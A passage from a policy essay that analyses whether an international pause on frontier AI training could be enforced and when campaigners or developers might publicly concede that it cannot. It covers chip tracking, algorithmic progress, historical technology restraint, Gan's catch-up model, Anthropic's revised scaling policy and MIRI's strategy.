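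Cheating would also have to happen on a huge scale. William Fithian, a statistician and another of the researchers, estimates that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone cheating would have to take over a fleet that size and convince inspectors that the chips were doing something else.

The researchers say such a pause could last a decade or more. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep cooperating. They say the pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips and would require strict monitoring of chip factories. They also say it could turn today's frontier developers into privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify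 that the other has, so it addresses the premise about enforcement but leaves open whether governments will agree.

### The chips already in use

Replacing the old chips would take time, and inspectors would have to find and monitor them in the meantime. Krueger says that more than 99.9 percent could be located and governed. The chips are expensive, and Fithian points out that their owners leave long paper trails in sales and tax records. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), however, newly produced chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

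Even if only 0.1 percent of advanced AI chips were missing, it could matter. In a world with 20 million such chips, that would be 20,000, and a government that had them all would need 20 to 30 months to repeat Astra's training. That is slow enough for a pause to be useful, but not for it to last a decade if training methods keep improving.

Inspectors must also confirm that the chips they have found are not training anything. Fithian admits the tools for this are still in development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a technical forum post, sets demanding standards for checking that chips run only finished models, and says its author knows of no prototype that meets them.

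Inference-only chips leave another gap, because an approved model could help researchers invent better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that inspectors would have to check that nobody used capable models for prohibited research. That is difficult because inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every cluster. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests auditing the jobs that use the most computing power and limiting how long AI agents may work on their own. Either measure would make a pause more intrusive than a ban on making certain chips.

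### How soon would better methods defeat a pause?

This is the strongest of the four premises. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how many chips it would take to repeat Astra's training in the same time, starting from 100,000 chips. The last row shows the case in which a pause slows research.

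| Compute needed halves every | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 550 | 3 |
| 14 months | 5,100 | 260 |
| 24 months | 18,000 | 3,100 |

If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, nobody could enforce a ten-year pause on training models like Astra. But by then, training a new Astra would give a cheat little advantage, since everyone could run the original. A model that needed 100 times as much compute as Astra would take about 55,000 chips to train after five years and about 300 after ten. A pause could therefore last a decade only if it slowed research considerably.

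A pause would probably slow progress in training methods somewhat. The estimate covers 2012 to 2023, when researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. During the pause they would have much less, and fewer people would work openly on training methods if doing so were illegal. But researchers would have AI models to help them, which they mostly lacked between 2012 and 2023.

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about their paper *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest that every pause may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for regulators to catch. How soon this happens depends partly on the number of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) notes that if countries keep adding computing power during a pause, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The hardwired pause reduces this problem by ending the production of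 training chips. Hidden chips would also wear out, and their owner would struggle to replace them.

Whether a pause can be enforced also depends on when it begins. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, argues that the more capable the permitted models are, the faster a violator can use them to reach a dangerous level. A stop today would therefore be easier to enforce than one two years from now. *The Closing Window* adds that enforcement would become harder if chip production spread to more factories or developers learned to split training across many sites, and that both could happen. The claim that no agreement can stop AI may become true later even if it is false now.

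### Technologies that countries held back

Some people believe AI is unstoppable because they think nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, challenged this in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a source of much of the current argument against inevitability. She complained that people worried about AI often dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She listed valuable technologies that people had pursued slowly or not at all, including human cloning, genetically modified food and nuclear power. She also noted that countries had barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even without an explicit agreement not to.

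Human reproductive cloning comes closest to a worldwide stop. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has credibly reported one since. But few people want a cloned child, and the method was very unreliable, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts. A country that refrains from cloning also loses no money or power to one that doesn't. Even so, a scientist broke a taboo in the same field in 2018, when He Jiankui of China announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

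European consumers and governments have kept genetically modified crops, a profitable technology, out of most of Europe's fields for decades, but they did not stop its development elsewhere. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one commercially, a type of maize. American and Brazilian farmers went on planting modified crops on a vast scale, and Europe imports much of their soya to feed its animals.

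Germany's rejection of nuclear power shows how quickly policy can change. In 2010, when reactors supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity, the government extended their operating lives. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it reversed that decision and closed eight reactors within the year. The last three shut in April 2023. Germany accepted a large economic loss, but it could buy electricity from its neighbours and use other fuels. France kept its reactors and China built many more, and neither gained a military advantage over Germany by doing so.

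| Technology | How far the restraint reached | Commercial value | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Almost everywhere | Small | None |
| Genetically modified crops | Most of Europe | Large | Little |
| Nuclear power | Germany and a few other countries | Large | Little for a country that has renounced nuclear weapons |
| Frontier AI | Nowhere yet | Very large | Potentially decisive |

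Frontier AI does not closely resemble any of the three. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Governments also expect AI to help them direct weapons and find weaknesses in enemy computers. A general could not ignore a rival's AI the way European farmers could ignore what Brazil planted.

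Weapons treaties are a better comparison for military AI development. In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union did include inspections, and almost 2,700 missiles were destroyed under it. Each side kept many other nuclear weapons, which made giving up these missiles easier to accept. The treaty remained in force for three decades before the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that China, which had never signed, was free to build the same missiles.

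## When to concede it in public

A public concession is an open statement by a developer, government or campaigner that AI development cannot be stopped. Believing this, planning for it and announcing it are separate steps. For example, a campaigner who privately gives a joint pause a 3 percent chance can move her money into defences against engineered viruses without saying why.

Some fallback plans weaken the attempt to stop AI development even if nobody announces them. In the autumn of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), under which AI companies should stop, and their employees should quit, regardless of what rivals do. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it will probably fail, so as a fallback he wants companies that take alignment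 seriously to keep competing. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this fallback amounts to racing, since those companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they could to gain time for making it safe. His objection applies only to plans that speed up AI, and not to measures such as fixing software flaws or tightening security at biology laboratories, which make sense whether or not anyone stops.

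### Why a concession is itself a signal

In the assurance game, a developer pauses only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. A developer that is 70 percent confident would therefore pause, but if a respected figure announces that nobody will ever stop, and this lowers the developer's confidence to 60 percent, it keeps racing. Its rival then has reason to race too, which makes the announcement come true.

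The effect depends on who makes the announcement. Few developers would change their plans because a blogger had given up on a pause. But when Amodei called a pause infeasible in November, rivals also learned something about Anthropic's likely plans. Such statements can spread within hours, as the September endorsements of a slower pace did, and a statement that excuses everyone from stopping would be easier to endorse than those were.

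In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who describes a feeling of "inevitability and helplessness" among people who create AI. She says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. This is one observer's impression, but people who feel this way might welcome a credible stop signal. They would be less likely to ask for one after hearing that it was impossible.

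People also tend to hear a narrow concession as a broad one. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a pause that binds both America and China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. A developer that announces it can't stop alone gives opponents of a joint pause a statement they can quote.

### The case for candour

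The best reason to concede is honesty. People choose careers and donate money partly because of what leading campaigners tell them about the odds. A campaigner who calls a stop achievable while privately thinking it hopeless misleads them, and if they find out, they will trust her next warning less. Silence can also mislead people. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, worried in *We're Not Ready* that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported.

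People can usually be honest about the odds of a stop without saying "cannot". Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of a stop can say so. "It probably won't happen, and we are trying anyway" is more accurate than "it can't be stopped", and it lowers other people's expectations less.

False hope also uses up money and political attention that could have gone into defences instead of inspectors and chip registers that nobody ever uses. How much it uses up depends on the preparations. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend that the United States prepare for a possible slowdown with "low-regret" actions, which do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown. Continuing to hope costs little if people prepare in this way, but a worldwide inspection system would cost much more.

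### A decision rule

Suppose a successful stop would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and the same effort spent on damage limitation would cut it by 1. If the attempt to stop has a chance p of succeeding, it cuts the risk by 20p points on average. That is less than 1 only if p is below 5 percent, so giving up is right only below that threshold. More generally, the threshold is the cut from damage limitation divided by the cut from a successful stop.

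| Cut from a successful stop | Cut from damage limitation | Give up if the chance of a stop is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 point | 5% |
| 5 points | 1 point | 20% |
| 53 points | 1 point | 1.9% |
| 20 points | 15 points | 75% |

The 53 points come from a scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which a 12-month joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent. The last row uses Alexander's numbers. He puts the overall risk at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of his fallback would work at least 90 percent of the time, which would cut the risk by about 15 points. Someone who shares his optimism and could achieve that whole reduction should usually work on the fallback. No single campaigner could, though, and if her effort achieved a tenth of it, the threshold would be 7.5 percent.

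Conceding in public changes the calculation if it lowers the chance of a stop. Suppose a campaigner puts that chance at 8 percent. Trying for a stop is worth 1.6 points to her and damage limitation is worth 1, so she should keep trying. If she announces that AI can't be stopped and this halves the chance, trying is worth only 0.8 points and damage limitation becomes the better choice. She would then seem to have been right to concede, although her announcement caused the change. An announcement that halves the chance has this effect on anyone who starts between 5 and 10 percent, so the rule should use the chance before anyone concedes.

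So far, the rule assumes that the attempt ends when she gives up. Usually other people carry on, so her loss depends on how much her leaving lowers the chance of a stop. If she leaves quietly and the chance falls from 8 to 7 percent, she loses 0.2 points and gains 1 from damage limitation, so she should leave. If she concedes publicly as she leaves and the chance falls to 2 percent, she loses 1.2 points, which is more than she gains. With these numbers, a public concession does more harm than good if it lowers the chance by more than five percentage points. A little-known researcher can hardly do that, but the head of a frontier developer might.

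The rule suits people deciding how best to reduce a danger that others are creating. Häggström does not think developers should use it. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome, and he compares Amodei's pacing to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down slightly instead of stopping. On this view, a developer has no excuse for continuing, even if it is right that its rivals will never stop.

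### When dangerous training becomes too small to detect

A campaigner could decide in advance what would make her concede, just as a pause needs a trigger. The five lines below are invented to test this idea. Some borrow from published work, but no author seems to have proposed any of them as a point at which to concede in public.

One possible line is the point at which dangerous training runs become too small for inspectors to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how a pause could fail even before then. In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause while one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap it closes each month through diffusion. With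 a constant, it catches up with the paused leader in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

During an honest pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later has a higher a and a shorter T. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a doubles every year. If δ is 0.132 and δG/a is 3.9 when the pause begins, the formula gives a T of 12 months for a programme that starts then, 8.2 months for one that starts a year later and 5.2 months for one that starts two years later. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 12, 8.61 and 5.74 months.

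A shorter catch-up time gives the leader less time to respond, so inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. If the leader has w months to respond, inspectors must be able to uncover a secret programme at an average rate of at least 0.383/w per month to deter the follower, where 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.0556 per month, because monitoring would then cost that country more than it gains from the pause. The agreement therefore needs w to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

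| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

By month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, too little time remains for the follower to catch up. The agreement also fails from the start if the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, because it would then catch up in 4.4 months.

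Gan chose illustrative values for the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so none of these dates is a forecast. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the example, a leader that waited out the full pause would still finish first, in month 39.6, so the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating if finishing first were all that mattered.

In this example, the agreement fails because the countries won't pay for monitoring, even though cheating can still be detected. That would justify conceding that a pause on those terms was no longer workable. The countries could still negotiate a new one with cheaper monitoring or a freeze on computing power, which would keep the catch-up time from shrinking. A broader concession makes sense only if dangerous runs become so small that no affordable inspection could find them. Falling chip prices bring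 that closer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, chips for a secret project that cost $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years.

### Four other lines

**The weights of a dangerous model are public.** Zvi declares in a heading of *AI #179 Part 2* that frontier models with open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, so it would be reasonable to concede that it can't be stopped and to work on defences against it. But training a more capable successor would still take a large cluster, which governments could find and shut down. Conceding that nobody can stop further development would be justified only if the public model were good enough at AI research to help small, hidden projects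 build something worse.

**A stop signal is issued and ignored.** The closest published proposal is in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). A company would unilaterally stop its capability research and move staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause. Resuming would mean giving up on that one attempt, under a condition the company had set beforehand. Irving also warns that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals intend, so an observable condition is better, such as whether any rival has stopped within 60 days.

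How much we learn from an ignored signal to stop depends on who gave it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that developers can stop together at all. If they can, they would obey a trusted agency 80 percent of the time and a petition 10 percent of the time. If they ignored the agency, the chance that they can stop together would fall to about 5 percent, the threshold in the original example. If they ignored a petition, it would fall only to about 18 percent. The failure of the 2023 open letter was therefore a poor reason to give up.

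**A leading state formally refuses.** When reporters asked about the threat AI poses, Trump accused "negative forces" of raising dangers that won't happen and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. That dismissed the danger but didn't formally refuse a specific agreement, and even a formal refusal could be temporary. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Yet he expects that an AI incident with a large death toll would send Trump straight to Xi to negotiate a stop. He says the tools to verify a stop don't exist yet. If he is right, a refusal is a reason to switch from lobbying for a treaty to working on verification.

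**A set date passes with no institution.** A date is easy to check, but people often choose one arbitrarily. A campaigner could derive it from her own forecast. Suppose she sees a 20 percent chance that an institution able to call a stop will appear by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the four years from 2027 at 5 points a year. If none has appeared by the end of 2028, her estimate should fall to 10/90, or about 11 percent, and a year later to 5/85, or about 6 percent, if there is still none. Conceding in 2028 would be too early under the 5 percent rule. Announcing the date would also give opponents a reason to stall until it passed, so it works better as a date for reviewing the evidence than as a deadline.

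| Line | What it could justify conceding | What could reverse the concession |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous training too small to detect | That inspectors can enforce a pause | Better detection, or controls built into chips |
| Weights of a dangerous model public | That anyone can withdraw that model | Almost nothing |
| Stop signal ignored | That this source can coordinate a pause | A source with more control over developers |
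| Leading state refuses | That a joint stop will happen under this government | An election or a disaster |
| Date passes with no institution | That an institution will arrive on the expected schedule | Legislation or a new negotiation |

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It repeated this commitment in October 2024 in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, the company instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and narrowed the circumstances in which it would delay development.

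Anthropic argues in the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous capability, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Such a pledge can do more harm than having none, because it discourages the company from admitting danger.

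Anthropic conceded only that it would not stop alone. It did not rule out a stop by all developers together or by governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry, and in June the company offered to slow down if others verifiably did. In November, Amodei went much further and called any pause infeasible. OpenAI's statement that month shows that a developer can keep building without conceding so much. The company wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same.

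Anthropic lost some trust through the withdrawal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies. But a commenter on that piece recalls Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change mainly as a question of trust. A rival that read Anthropic's conditional promise in June had good reason to doubt it, and a developer that needs to be more than two-thirds confident has little room for doubt.

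Gan's model partly tests Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe. If the leading country pauses alone for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. If it uses that computing power to serve customers instead, the risk falls only to 71 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. They also assume that the leading country is six months ahead, whereas Anthropic has American rivals close behind it. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for a single company than for the United States.

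### MIRI after "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, announced that the institute was adopting a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, and that people should aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by how much they improved the log odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 percent, so people had a reason to keep working however bad the odds looked. His pessimism seems to have been sincere, although the April Fools' Day date let readers take the post as a joke.

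Yudkowsky conceded that researchers would not learn to align AI in time, but he did not concede that governments were unable to stop its development. A year later, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In the comments on a repost of the essay, a reader drafted a statement for other people to sign. Signatories would admit that a halt would be very hard and promise to support a major worldwide plan, without claiming that any one lab should pause unilaterally. That wording acknowledges the difficulty without lowering anyone's expectation that the signatories would join.

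In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over its own alignment research. By September 2026 Nate Soares, who helps run MIRI, had made its case on Tucker Carlson's show. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* found this more surprising than another campaigner's appearance with Joe Rogan. By then, giving up on alignment had become MIRI's main argument for a halt, since if nobody can make superintelligent AI safe, the remaining option is not to build it.

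Public despair may still have discouraged people who could have helped, although nobody has measured how many. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) links to a 2025 post in which the AI safety writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse objected to people spreading the message that the situation is hopeless. If MIRI had also declared in 2022 that a halt was impossible, it would have had difficulty campaigning for one when the Hugging Face attack and anger about data centres brought the issue to a much larger audience.

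### Concessions that can be taken back

A reversible concession can be better than either carrying on or giving up for good. Suppose a stop is impossible unless a disaster changes the politics. There is a 10 percent chance of such a disaster, and a stop would then have a 40 percent chance of success. The overall chance is 4 percent, which is below the threshold in the original example. With the same 20 points from a stop and 1 from damage limitation, the choices compare as follows:

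| Choice | Average cut in risk |
|---|---|
| Keep trying throughout | 0.8 points |
| Concede for good and limit damage | 1.0 points |
| Limit damage now, but return to the attempt after a disaster | 1.7 points |

If the earlier concession halved the chance of a stop after the disaster, the last option would still be worth 1.3 points. That option works only if someone keeps the plans and verification tools ready and the disaster leaves enough time to use them.

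A public concession can be worded to leave room for a later pause. A campaign group could announce that it doesn't expect the United States and China to agree on a pause before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and that it is moving most of its staff to biosecurity until then. It could promise to reconsider sooner if either government accepts inspections. Developers would learn what the group expects and for how long, without being told that a pause is impossible. A developer could similarly announce that it won't pause alone this year, and name the rivals that would have to pause too and the checks it would need to change its mind.

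Such statements have a weakness, because a developer could renew its concession every year and never stop. A final concession is at least clear, and it frees people to put all their effort into defence. But it makes sense only when no plausible event could bring the chance of a stop back above the threshold, for example if anyone could train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers. By then hardly anyone would still expect a pause, so a public concession would do little harm.
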